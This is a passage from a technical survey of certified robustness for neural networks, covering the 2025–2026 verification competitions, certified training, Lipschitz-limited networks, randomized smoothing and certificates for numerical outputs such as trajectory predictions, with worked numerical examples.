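α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods above, won in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it finished ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 ranking has Vibecheck in second place, with a score within 3% of the winner's. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. PyRAT and NeuralSAT came third and fourth.

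In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting, proved 544. Several benchmarks exaggerate this gap by leaving out problems that linear bounds can solve, but many of α,β-CROWN's proofs clearly depend on splitting. The teams adjust their tools to the benchmarks, so an engineer with a new network may see a lower success rate.

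Verification tools can now settle aviation problems that earlier attempts could not finish. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Proofs originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 properties with a limit of 116 seconds per property. Seven tools also settled every problem for a set of networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, the largest of which has 262,000 parameters.

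Image classifiers are harder to verify. On two networks with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters that sort small photographs into 100 classes, α,β-CROWN settled 80% of the problems. The developers of α,β-CROWN had proposed this benchmark and removed the problems that plain CROWN could prove. The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but its benchmark has only 18 problems, and in some only a single pixel changes.

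The number of inputs can affect how hard a network is to verify more than the number of parameters does. In one driving benchmark, one network generates camera images of a vehicle ahead, and another estimates the distance to the vehicle from those images. The proof must show that the estimate stays close to the distance requested from the generator. Some of these networks have tens of millions of parameters but only five inputs, so a verifier can divide the input ranges into small pieces instead of splitting thousands of ReLU units. The two leading tools settled 20 of the 21 problems. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it provides little assurance about real camera images that look different.

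Other driving benchmarks simplify the task. The traffic-sign networks have up to 1.8 million parameters, most of which can take only the values 1 and −1. An object-detection benchmark replaces the main part of the detector with a much smaller network and uses images of 52 by 52 pixels. In a benchmark on camera movement for indoor robots, the camera shifts by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. The organisers added an adaptive cruise control benchmark in 2026, but none of the benchmarks is listed as a trajectory predictor.

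### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Verifiers do poorly on networks that weren't trained to be verified. Adversarial training makes a network hard to fool, but the bounds a verifier computes for it are usually too loose to prove robustness in reasonable time. Certified training tightens the bounds by including them in the training loss, the quantity that training reduces.

In the worked network, the usual loss for a margin $m$ is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. The observed input has a margin of 3 and a loss of 0.05. Adversarial training would use the worst input an attack can find, which has a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.31. Training on intervals would use their lower bound on the margin, −2, which gives a loss of 2.13. The true worst-case loss always lies between the attack's loss and the intervals' loss.

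Reducing the interval loss forces the bounds to become tighter, so that even the cheapest verifier can certify the finished network. The price is accuracy, because training also suppresses weights that help to tell the classes apart but widen the intervals. Most current methods therefore mix the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{interval}}, \qquad 0\le\lambda\le1 .$$

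A small $\lambda$ preserves more accuracy but requires more branch and bound. Linear bounds are tighter than intervals, but training on them has produced worse networks. This is apparently because the resulting loss changes abruptly as the weights change, which makes it hard to reduce.

The table shows Ladner and colleagues' results for networks trained with a mixed loss of this type. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in 10 classes, and TinyImageNet has slightly larger ones in 200. The radius is the most that each colour value may change (an L-infinity limit), on a scale from 0 to 1. For each network, α,β-CROWN was run on 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

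| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

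Ordinary networks classify about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Certifying changes of up to 0.8% of the brightness range lowers accuracy on unaltered images by more than 10 percentage points, and a third of the images still have no certificate. For changes of up to about 3%, the network misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered images. Few engineers would accept that error rate in a road-sign classifier, though accuracy may fall less for signs, which are more uniform than the photographs in CIFAR-10.

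The unsettled images also make it impossible to tell which network is more robust at the smallest CIFAR-10 radius. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, compared with 66.0% to 72.6% for the standard network. Across all six networks, 2,994 images reached the time limit, using about 35 days of computing time without an answer.

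Two papers from 2026 use distillation to try to recover some accuracy. In distillation, one network (the student) is trained to imitate another (the teacher). In both papers, the teacher is an adversarially trained network of the same design, which is more accurate but hard to certify. The student is still trained on interval bounds, and its certificates come from verifying the student itself.

The papers differ in what the student imitates. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trains the student to stay close to the values that enter the teacher's last layer, even when the student's input is under attack. Interval bounds on the student's values extend this requirement to the whole perturbation set. The students were more accurate than models from earlier certified training and had far higher certified robustness than their teachers.

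In contrast, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) trains the student to imitate only the teacher's final class probabilities, and the interval loss provides the rest of the training signal. In the paper's own comparison under equal conditions, the largest gain in certified accuracy over imitating the inner values was 5.4 percentage points. No other team seems to have repeated the comparison yet. Both papers cover only ReLU networks for images and L-infinity distances.

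### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

Another approach is to design the network so that a certificate requires almost no calculation. A network's Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest factor by which it can amplify a change: if the input moves by a distance $d$, the list of scores moves by at most $Ld$. For L2 distances, one score can then gain on another by at most $\sqrt2\,Ld$. As Brau and colleagues explain, this turns the lead of the winning class $i^*$ over its closest rival directly into a certified radius:

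$$r = \frac{F_{i^*}(x)-\max_{j\ne i^*}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L} .$$

The network produces the scores anyway, so the certificate comes from a single run, and it is deterministic.

Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit on $L$. In the worked network, the first layer amplifies a change by at most $\sqrt8$, or 2.83, the largest singular value of its weights. The ReLU functions and the output layer don't amplify changes. With a lead of 3, the certified L2 radius is $3/(\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt8)=0.75$, half the true distance of 1.5 to the nearest tie. The formula gives a smaller radius because it assumes a change in $x_1$, which the first layer amplifies most, even though such a change raises both scores equally near the tie. Linear relaxation, recalculated for an L2 ball, certifies a radius of about 1.03.

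In deep networks, these losses multiply. If the estimate for each of ten layers overstates the amplification by a factor of two, the radius shrinks by a factor of about a thousand. Researchers therefore build every layer so that it cannot amplify a change, which keeps $L$ at 1 or below, and then train the network to produce large leads. Standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so a transformer needs a modified design.

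### Choosing between proof and sampling

Randomized smoothing is the alternative to all these methods. It uses sampling and needs no access to the weights, so it is the only one of these options that works if a supplier provides a classifier only as a program that returns classes.

If the developers have access to the weights, the choice of method usually depends next on the norm. For L-infinity limits, such as a small error in every pixel, verification is the better choice if the network has at most a few million parameters and the developers can retrain it. For L2 limits, a Lipschitz-limited network or sampling usually gives larger radii. Current verifiers cannot certify useful radii for image networks with tens of millions of parameters, so sampling is the realistic option for those networks. It gives L2 certificates with a stated chance of error.

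The choice of method can also depend on how much time is available. Branch and bound is suitable for testing before release, when a verifier can spend minutes on each recorded input and a timeout only leaves that input without a certificate. It is too slow for a vehicle that needs a certificate several times per second. A Lipschitz-limited network produces a certificate with every answer, and interval or linear bounds may be fast enough for a small network. Sampling thousands of noisy copies within a fraction of a second requires a very fast model or a lot of hardware.

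## Certifying large classifiers by random sampling

Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier using only its predictions. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each copy and counts the predictions as votes. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, no small change to the input can change the result, however complicated the network is. The certificate applies only to the smoothed model, which returns the winning class, so the base model's prediction may still change after a tiny change to the input.

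### Counting votes

For a base model $f$ and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ (sigma) on every number in the input, the smoothed model is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a large network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, estimate them as follows:

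1. Run the base model on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run it on a fresh set of copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound $p$ on the candidate's true share of the vote. The bound may exceed the true share with probability at most $\alpha$, usually 0.1%.
4. If $p$ is above one half, return the candidate and the radius $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise abstain.

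The inverse normal function $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ gives the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.975)=1.96$. The second step needs fresh copies because reusing those from the first would overstate the share of a class that had the highest count partly by chance.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the candidate gets 99,000 of 100,000 votes. The lower bound on its share is 0.989, slightly below the observed 0.99. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.989)=2.29$, the certified L2 radius is about 1.15.

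### The worst possible base model

Cohen and colleagues' theorem makes no assumptions about the base model. If class A has a share of at least $p_A$ and every other class has at most $p_B$, with $p_A \ge p_B$, the smoothed model returns A for every change shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The procedure sets $p_B = 1-p_A$, which gives the simpler formula in step 4.

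The proof treats the noisy copies as a cloud around the input, which shifts by $\delta$ when the input changes by $\delta$. The vote count doesn't show where in the cloud the copies that voted against A lie, so the proof must assume that the shift moves as much of the cloud as possible into the region of votes against A. Probability grows most at the points farthest along the direction of $\delta$, so in the worst case a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$ divides the input space in two. The base model returns A on the side nearer the original input and a rival class on the other.

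For A to have a share $p$, this boundary must lie at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the input. After the shift, A's share is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which falls to one half exactly when the shift reaches the boundary. In the example, a shift of length 1 would reduce A's share from 98.9% to 61% at worst, so A would still win.

The same half-space shows that the radius cannot be improved without more information about the base model. For any input change longer than the radius, some base model with the same vote shares would give a different smoothed answer. The formula is exact for linear classifiers, but a neural network may be more robust than its certificate guarantees.

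Using the runner-up's actual share helps when the votes are spread over many classes. With shares of 40% and 10% and a sigma of 0.5, the procedure above abstains, while the full formula gives a radius of about 0.26, ignoring sampling error. According to *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), this matters most at high noise levels. However, the software then needs confidence bounds on two shares instead of one.

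### The ceiling on the radius, and abstention

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. If all $n$ copies agree, the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, because a class with that true share would win every vote with probability $\alpha$. For a sigma of 0.5 and an error allowance of 0.1%, the largest possible radii are:

| Noisy copies | Largest certified L2 radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
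| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

A classifier that ignores its input and always returns "stop" has an infinite true radius, but testing it on 100,000 noisy copies of an input certifies a radius of only 1.91. Using ten times as many copies raises this maximum by about 0.3.

Fewer copies are enough if the user wants the smoothed model's answer without a radius. Cohen and colleagues' method returns the most frequently predicted class if its lead over the runner-up is statistically significant, and abstains otherwise. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their model abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

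An attacker can make abstentions much more frequent. Inside the certified radius, the winning class keeps a true share above one half, but an attack can push that share so close to one half that a finite number of samples can't confirm the winner. The certificate therefore rules out a different answer but doesn't rule out an abstention. A vehicle that relies on a smoothed traffic-sign classifier needs a safe response for when the classifier abstains.

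A certificate can also cover abstention. In *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024) let the base model report high uncertainty instead of a class. They derive one radius within which the answer stays the same and confident, and another within which the model either keeps its answer or reports uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, the second radius was up to 21% larger than that of a model without the option to report uncertainty. This second guarantee suits a system that can slow down when it is unsure.

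### Noise against accuracy

The radius is proportional to sigma, but more noise also makes images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet model classified 67% of images correctly at a sigma of 0.25 and 44% at a sigma of 1. Beyond some point, more noise also shrinks the radius. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) attributes this to classes that occupy a narrow region of the input space. Strong noise moves most copies of an image from such a class out of that region, so the class loses the vote.

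The base model has to recognise noisy images, but ordinary classifiers aren't trained on them. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. In 2020, Salman and colleagues introduced denoised smoothing, which puts a noise-removing network in front of an existing classifier. The theorem still applies because the two networks together can be treated as the base model. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, as the denoiser and combined it with a standard classifier without further training. They apply a single denoising step. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) points out that extra steps add randomness of their own.

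*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) tested such a pair on ImageNet. The denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier has 305 million. Together they have about six times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. The table compares the paper's results with those from 2019. The first two rows use the best sigma for each radius.

| ImageNet method | Noisy copies | Certified at L2 radius 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 |
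|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, training on noise | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Diffusion denoising, fixed sigma | 10,000 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 24.0% |
| Dual smoothing, sigma chosen per image | 10,000 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

These figures depend heavily on the details of the set-up. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) certified only 51.6% at radius 0.5 in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, using the same types of denoiser and classifier, the same sigma and the same number of copies.

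Denoised images differ from the photographs the classifier learned from, which is a known weakness of pairing a denoiser with a classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on the hardest cases of wrongly estimated noise. On handwritten digits, this raised certified accuracy at radius 1.25 from the best earlier method's 89.8% to 92.0%.

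Dual smoothing addresses a different problem, that the best sigma varies from image to image. Simply choosing sigma for each image can invalidate the certificate, because the theorem assumes the same sigma throughout the ball. An altered image could receive another sigma and therefore a different vote. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) constructs an example in which an earlier method that chooses sigma per image returns a false radius.

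In the dual method, a separate smoothed model chooses the noise level, sigma, for each input, and the software certifies that this choice stays constant within some radius. The final certified radius is the smaller of this radius and the classifier's, and the total error allowance is the sum of the allowances for the two certificates. On CIFAR-10, certification took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

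The method outperformed an earlier way of varying sigma at most radii. But in the ImageNet results, a fixed sigma of 0.5 did at least as well at every tested radius up to 1.5, and a fixed sigma of 1 did better at radius 2. An engineer who knows the required radius is better off with a fixed sigma.

### Why the average certified radius misleads

Many papers summarise a smoothed model by its average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a useless model can get the highest score, because $\Phi^{-1}$ is steep near 1. Raising the winning share from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about $0.7\sigma$ to its radius. On a hard image, the share would have to rise from 0 to 0.76 for the same gain.

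In one example, two classes are equally common and sigma is 1. One model always returns the same class, so it is wrong on half the images. The other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. The constant model has a higher average certified radius with 50 copies per image (0.565 against 0.544), a lower one with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and a higher one again with 200 or more (0.913 against 0.909 at 200).

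The team then exploited the flaw. They discarded hard images during training, showed the easy ones more often and searched for noise that still caused mistakes on them. At a sigma of 1, this raised the average radius on CIFAR-10 to 0.844, compared with the previous best of 0.815 and 0.534 for plain training on noise. Yet the new model classified only 42.0% of images correctly, against 51.5% for plain training. Seven of the 13 papers the team surveyed claimed the best results based on this average alone.

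They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius or, if the number of copies varies, the distribution of winning shares across the test set. For a road-sign classifier, the hard images probably include dirty, faded and half-hidden signs, and a high average radius could come entirely from clean signs in good light.

### Small changes to every pixel

Gaussian smoothing certifies an L2 ball, and vote shares alone are not enough to certify any perturbation outside it. An L2 ball of radius $R$ contains an L-infinity ball of radius only $R/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension. This radius is tiny for images because $d$ is large.

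A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. The square root of 150,528 is about 388, so an L2 radius of 1 allows all the numbers to change at once by 1/388, or 0.0026, which is about two thirds of one brightness level.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so an L2 certificate must have a radius of at least 1.74 to cover changes of up to 8/255 in every number. The smoothed model with the average radius of 0.844 certified 23.1% of images at an L2 radius of 1.75, the highest share in that comparison. The networks that Ladner and colleagues trained for verification certified 35.5% of images for changes of up to 8/255, using deterministic proofs.

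Higher resolution doesn't always reduce the per-pixel error that an L2 radius covers because, as Cohen and colleagues argue, larger images remain recognisable under more noise. If an image has 16 times as many pixels and the extra ones only repeat the same detail, averaging blocks of 16 cuts the noise by a factor of four. Sigma can then be four times larger, which cancels the growth of $\sqrt d$. For a track of nine two-dimensional positions, $\sqrt d$ is only 4.2, so an L2 radius of 10 centimetres covers an error of about 2.4 centimetres in every coordinate.

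### Reducing the number of model runs

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image using 100,000 noisy copies. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops Lipschitz-limited networks with over a billion parameters, calls this much computation prohibitive and argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses.

Reducing the chance of error shortens the certified radius only slightly, though the chance can never reach zero. In the worked example, lowering the allowed chance from one in a thousand to one in a million shortens the radius by about 1%. At 9,000 certificates an hour, there would then be at most one false certificate about every 110 hours, on average.

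A stronger objection to random sampling is the amount of computation it requires. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' measurements, a smoothed network certified 56.1% of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 0.14 but needed 2,000 runs per image. A much larger LipNeXt network, with two billion parameters, certified 41.2% at that radius with one run per image.

A tighter confidence interval can eliminate many of these runs. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that the standard interval is wider than necessary because a vote count can take only $n+1$ values. He uses a random number $w$ between 0 and 1 in the calculation to make the chance of error exactly $\alpha$. For a unanimous vote, the lower bound rises from $\alpha^{1/n}$ to $(\alpha/w)^{1/n}$. With 100 copies and $w=0.5$, the ceiling in the table above rises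 from 0.75 to 0.78.

His other proposal is to stop sampling as soon as the answer is clear. The user first fixes the radius to certify. A radius of 0.5 at a sigma of 0.5 requires a true share above $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%. The software checks the vote after 2, 4, 8, ... copies, and allots an error allowance of $\alpha/(k(k+1))$ to the check after $2^k$ copies. These allowances add up to $\alpha$, so repeated checking doesn't raise the total chance of error. If the first 64 copies all agree, the lower bound on the true share is 84.7%, and the software can certify the image without the other 99,936. Images with a true share close to 84.1% still need many copies, and the result is only a yes or no for the chosen radius.

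Replacing the vote with an estimate saves more time but can remove the guarantee. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a network to predict the certified radius, and its predictions were too large on about a fifth of the test images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces sampling with a formula based on a linear approximation of the network near the input. It reports certification nearly ten times as fast and much higher accuracy, for example 81.0% at an L1 radius of 3 on CIFAR-10, compared with 29.2% for the best sampled result (the L1 length adds up the sizes of all the changes). The radius from this formula is guaranteed for the original network only if the approximation error is also bounded.

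Zargarbashi and colleagues give a weaker guarantee. Their proxy certificate is a quick test that approves an image if the base model's score for the predicted class on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run ordinary smoothing on 200 to 500 unlabelled images and choose the lowest value at which the proxy rarely approves images that smoothing could not certify. They guarantee that, on average, at most 5% of future images will be approved despite a perturbation having changed their prediction.

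With a smoothed ResNet-50 on ImageNet and an L2 radius of 0.14, the proxy approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. The proxy needed 51 runs per image, 50 of them to determine the class, while ordinary smoothing needed 2,000. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%. At radius 0.5, the proxy approved 29% of images, compared with 55% for smoothing.

The method loses ground at larger radii because the threshold has to allow for perturbed images, while the calibration images are clean. The permitted rate of false approvals during calibration is therefore not 5% but

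$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.05)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

At a sigma of 0.5, this is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14 and 0.4% for a radius of 0.5. With 500 calibration images, the method can't establish a rate below 1 in 501, which limits the radius to about 0.62. A version that runs up to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image in advance reached a radius of 0.75 on a larger model and approved 39% of images there.

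The 5% is a share of all images, not just the approved ones, so if the proxy approves 56%, up to 9% of its approvals could be false without breaking the guarantee. These errors can be concentrated in one class or one kind of scene, such as signs at night. The guarantee also no longer holds if the clean images on the road differ from the calibration set. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses that tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets. They also offer a fallback mode that runs the full certificate on every image the proxy rejects. At radius 0.14, this mode approved 72% of images with an average of 829 runs per image, but it doesn't remove the proxy's false approvals, because images the proxy approves never get the full test.

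## Certifying numerical outputs that have no upper limit

The theorem for smoothed classifiers works because a vote share lies between 0 and 1, but a predicted position has no such limits. If a trajectory predictor returns absurd positions for a few noisy copies of the input, those positions can dominate the average, and a small change to the input can make them more frequent.

If a predictor returns 2 metres for one coordinate on 9,999 of every 10,000 noisy copies and 10,000 metres on the remaining copy, the average is 3 metres. An input change of half a sigma can raise the frequency of the 10,000-metre output from 1 to 6.4 in 10,000, which moves the average to 8.4 metres. If that output were ten times larger, the average would move about ten times as far, so no limit on the shift holds for every predictor. Testing may miss the problem, because 99% of samples of 100 copies don't contain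 the extreme output.

The three main remedies are to limit the outputs, take the median instead of the average, or measure how much the outputs vary. This section compares them on one example, a smoothed predictor that returns 2 metres for one coordinate of a future position. Sigma is 0.2 metres, and the certificate must cover input changes of up to 0.1 metres in L2 length. On the noisy copies, the base model's outputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation (the "spread") of 0.3 metres.

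### Clamping the outputs and averaging them

If every output lies between $l$ and $u$, then $(f-l)/(u-l)$ lies between 0 and 1, and its average obeys the same mathematics as a vote share. For the average $g(x)$ over the noisy copies and any change $\delta$ no longer than $R$, this gives

$$l+(u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(z-\frac{R}{\sigma}\right)\;\le\; g(x+\delta)\;\le\; l+(u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(z+\frac{R}{\sigma}\right),\qquad z=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{g(x)-l}{u-l}\right).$$

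Bahari and colleagues obtain the limits by running the predictor on the whole training set and recording the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. A new track could produce a value outside this range, so they clamp the outputs, replacing values below $l$ with $l$ and values above $u$ with $u$. The certificate applies to the clamped predictor, even on tracks unlike any in the training set.

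With limits of −10 and 10 metres, an average of 2 metres lies 60% of the way through the range. The formula then gives bounds of −1.95 and 5.49 metres. This interval is more than 7 metres wide, twice the width of a traffic lane, so it is of little use to a planner.

The bounds are this wide because the formula uses the average and the range but ignores how closely the outputs agree. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Detection as Regression* that the bounds also depend on where the average lies. An average of 9 metres would have bounds of 7.48 and 9.68 metres, less than a third as wide, although the model is no steadier there. Narrower limits would tighten the bounds, but bringing them within 15 centimetres of the average would require shrinking the range to 0.78 metres, and clamping would then alter almost a fifth of the outputs.

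Averaging predictions without limiting their values can still make a predictor harder to fool, but it doesn't guarantee robustness. Schumann and colleagues averaged the predictions of Trajectron++ over 20 noisy copies of each vehicle track, without computing certified bounds. On the roundabout recordings, noise of 0.25 metres on the positions reduced the average displacement error (ADE) under their smallest attacks from 4.99 to 1.41 metres, but raised it on unaltered tracks from 0.12 to 0.34 metres.

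### Taking the median

Chiang and colleagues replace the average with the median, the value that half of the outputs don't exceed. Their proof turns the numerical problem back into a classification problem. For any threshold $t$, they label each noisy copy "yes" if its output is at most $t$ and "no" otherwise. The share of "yes" labels is a vote share, so the classifier theorem limits how far it can fall when the input changes.

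Choose $t$ so that the share is $\Phi(R/\sigma)$. After any change no longer than $R$, at least half of the outputs are still at or below $t$, so the new median cannot exceed $t$. The same argument from the other side gives the lower bound. With $q_p(x)$ for the value below which a share $p$ of the outputs lies,

$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)}(x)\;\le\;\operatorname{median}(x+\delta)\;\le\;q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(x).$$

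In the example, $R/\sigma$ is 0.5, so the bounds are the 30.85% and 69.15% quantiles of the outputs. If the outputs are normally distributed, these quantiles lie half a standard deviation on either side of the median, at 1.85 and 2.15 metres. For the predictor with the absurd outputs, both quantiles are exactly 2 metres, so the interval between the bounds has zero width.

No method that uses only the distribution of the outputs can give narrower bounds for the median, because the output of a linear predictor with the same spread would move by the full 15 centimetres when its input changes by 10 centimetres in the worst direction. The bounds are also exact for the straight-line predictor discussed earlier, which extends the last observed velocity for 12 steps. With a sigma of 0.2 metres, its final position has a spread of 3.54 metres, and the median bounds lie 1.77 metres on either side, which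 matches the worst case from the direct calculation. A spread of 0.3 metres is therefore optimistic for a final position unless the model, or a denoiser in front of it, suppresses most of the noise.

### Bounding the average through its variance and gradient

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, keep the average but also measure the variance $C$ of the outputs on the noisy copies. Moving the input by $\delta$ has the same effect as keeping the noisy copies where they are and giving more weight to those that lie in the direction of $\delta$. The weights themselves have a variance of $e^{\lVert\delta\rVert^2/\sigma^2}-1$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, reweighting can't move an average by more than the standard deviation of the outputs times that of the weights, so

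$$|g(x+\delta)-g(x)|\;\le\;\sqrt{C\left(e^{R^2/\sigma^2}-1\right)} .$$

In the example, the largest possible shift is $0.3\times0.533$, or 0.16 metres. An engineer who starts from a tolerance $\varepsilon$ on the output can instead solve for the radius, $R=\sigma\sqrt{\ln(1+\varepsilon^2/C)}$.

The exponential makes this bound a poor choice when the radius is much larger than sigma. The limit on the shift is 1.3 times the spread at a radius of one sigma, 7.3 times at two sigma and 90 times at three sigma. For normally distributed outputs, the median bounds at these radii are one, two and three times the spread.

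The variance alone doesn't reveal whether the outputs follow a steady slope or fluctuate in all directions. Zhang and Frank therefore add the gradient of the smoothed output. If $G$ is its length, meaning the rate at which the average changes in its steepest direction, then the largest shift is

$$R\,G+\sqrt{C-\sigma^2G^2}\;\sqrt{e^{R^2/\sigma^2}-1-\frac{R^2}{\sigma^2}} .$$

The first term is the shift along the slope, and the second allows for everything a straight line doesn't explain. $G$ can't exceed $\sqrt C/\sigma$, which is 1.5 in the example. It reaches that value only for a linear model, where the formula gives a limit of 0.15 metres. With a gradient of 1, the limit is 0.14 metres. If the average is flat at the observed input, the limit falls to 0.055 metres, about a third of the variance-only limit.

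The gradient equals the average of each output multiplied by the noise added to its input, divided by $\sigma^2$, so it can be estimated from the same noisy copies without access to the model's weights. When the outputs also have known limits, another version of the method combines those limits with the average, variance and gradient. This version has no closed formula, so each certificate requires a short numerical optimisation.

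### How the three compare

The ranking depends on how the outputs are distributed. The table gives the bounds in metres for the worked example and two others with the same sigma and radius, ignoring sampling error. For 60% of the noisy copies in the last row, the base model predicts that a pedestrian will stay at the kerb (0 metres), and for the other 40% it predicts that she will be 4 metres into the road.

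| Outputs on the noisy copies | Average, clamped to ±10 m | Median | Average, variance bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal around 2 m, spread 0.3 m | −1.95 to 5.49 | 1.85 to 2.15 | 1.84 to 2.16 |
| Normal around 2 m, spread 3.54 m | about −1.95 to 5.5 | 0.23 to 3.77 | 0.11 to 3.89 |
| 60% at 0 m, 40% at 4 m | −2.34 to 5.17 | 0 to 4 | 0.56 to 2.64 |

When the outputs form a single cluster, the median bounds and the variance bound are almost equally good. With two clusters, the variance bound is half as wide as the median bounds, but this is hardly an advantage because the average, 1.6 metres, is a position that the base model never predicts. The certificate guarantees that the prediction stays in this empty region. The median predicts that the pedestrian will wait, and its bounds correctly allow for a small disturbance changing that prediction to crossing.

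### Regions around a fixed value

*RS-Reg* and alpha-smoothing instead fix a region of acceptable outputs, then estimate how often the base model's outputs on noisy copies of the input fall inside it. *RS-Reg* (Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) defines robustness through the probability of staying in such a region. For averages of the outputs, the 2025 version of *RS-Reg* derives a certificate when the outputs are bounded, but only an asymptotic result when they are not.

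Alpha-smoothing can certify numerical outputs that have no upper limit because it trims extreme values. Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, and its uses include visual positioning for self-driving cars. The smoothed model runs the base model on $n$ noisy copies of the input, discards a share $\alpha$ of the outputs at each end and averages the rest. If at most $\alpha n$ outputs fall outside the acceptable range, trimming removes all of them, so the average must lie within it.

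In Zhang and Frank's tests of this method, one setting used 500 copies and an $\alpha$ of 0.49, which leaves little more than the median. For the trimmed average to stay in the region with 90% probability, each output must fall inside with a probability of about 54%. The half-space argument for classifiers then limits how far the input can move before the probability drops to that level. In the worked example, the region must extend 0.33 metres on either side of 2 metres for a radius of 0.1 metres, or 0.35 metres if the average must stay inside with 99.9% probability. Both distances are more than twice the median's 0.15 metres, because this method counts outputs that are too high and too low together, while the median treats each side separately.

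In return, the guarantee covers the output that the software computes from 500 copies, whereas the quantile and variance certificates apply to the exact median or average over infinitely many copies. In the example, a median of 100 outputs has a standard error of nearly 4 centimetres, so the computed prediction can fall slightly outside bounds that always contain the exact median.

Zhang and Frank object that both earlier methods centre their region on the base model's output for the noise-free input, although the deployed model is the smoothed one. An appendix to their paper instead describes RS-Reg's region as centred on the true value, which a vehicle could not know in advance. Zhang and Frank add that simply moving the centre to the smoothed prediction invalidates the guarantee, because the centre then depends on random samples.

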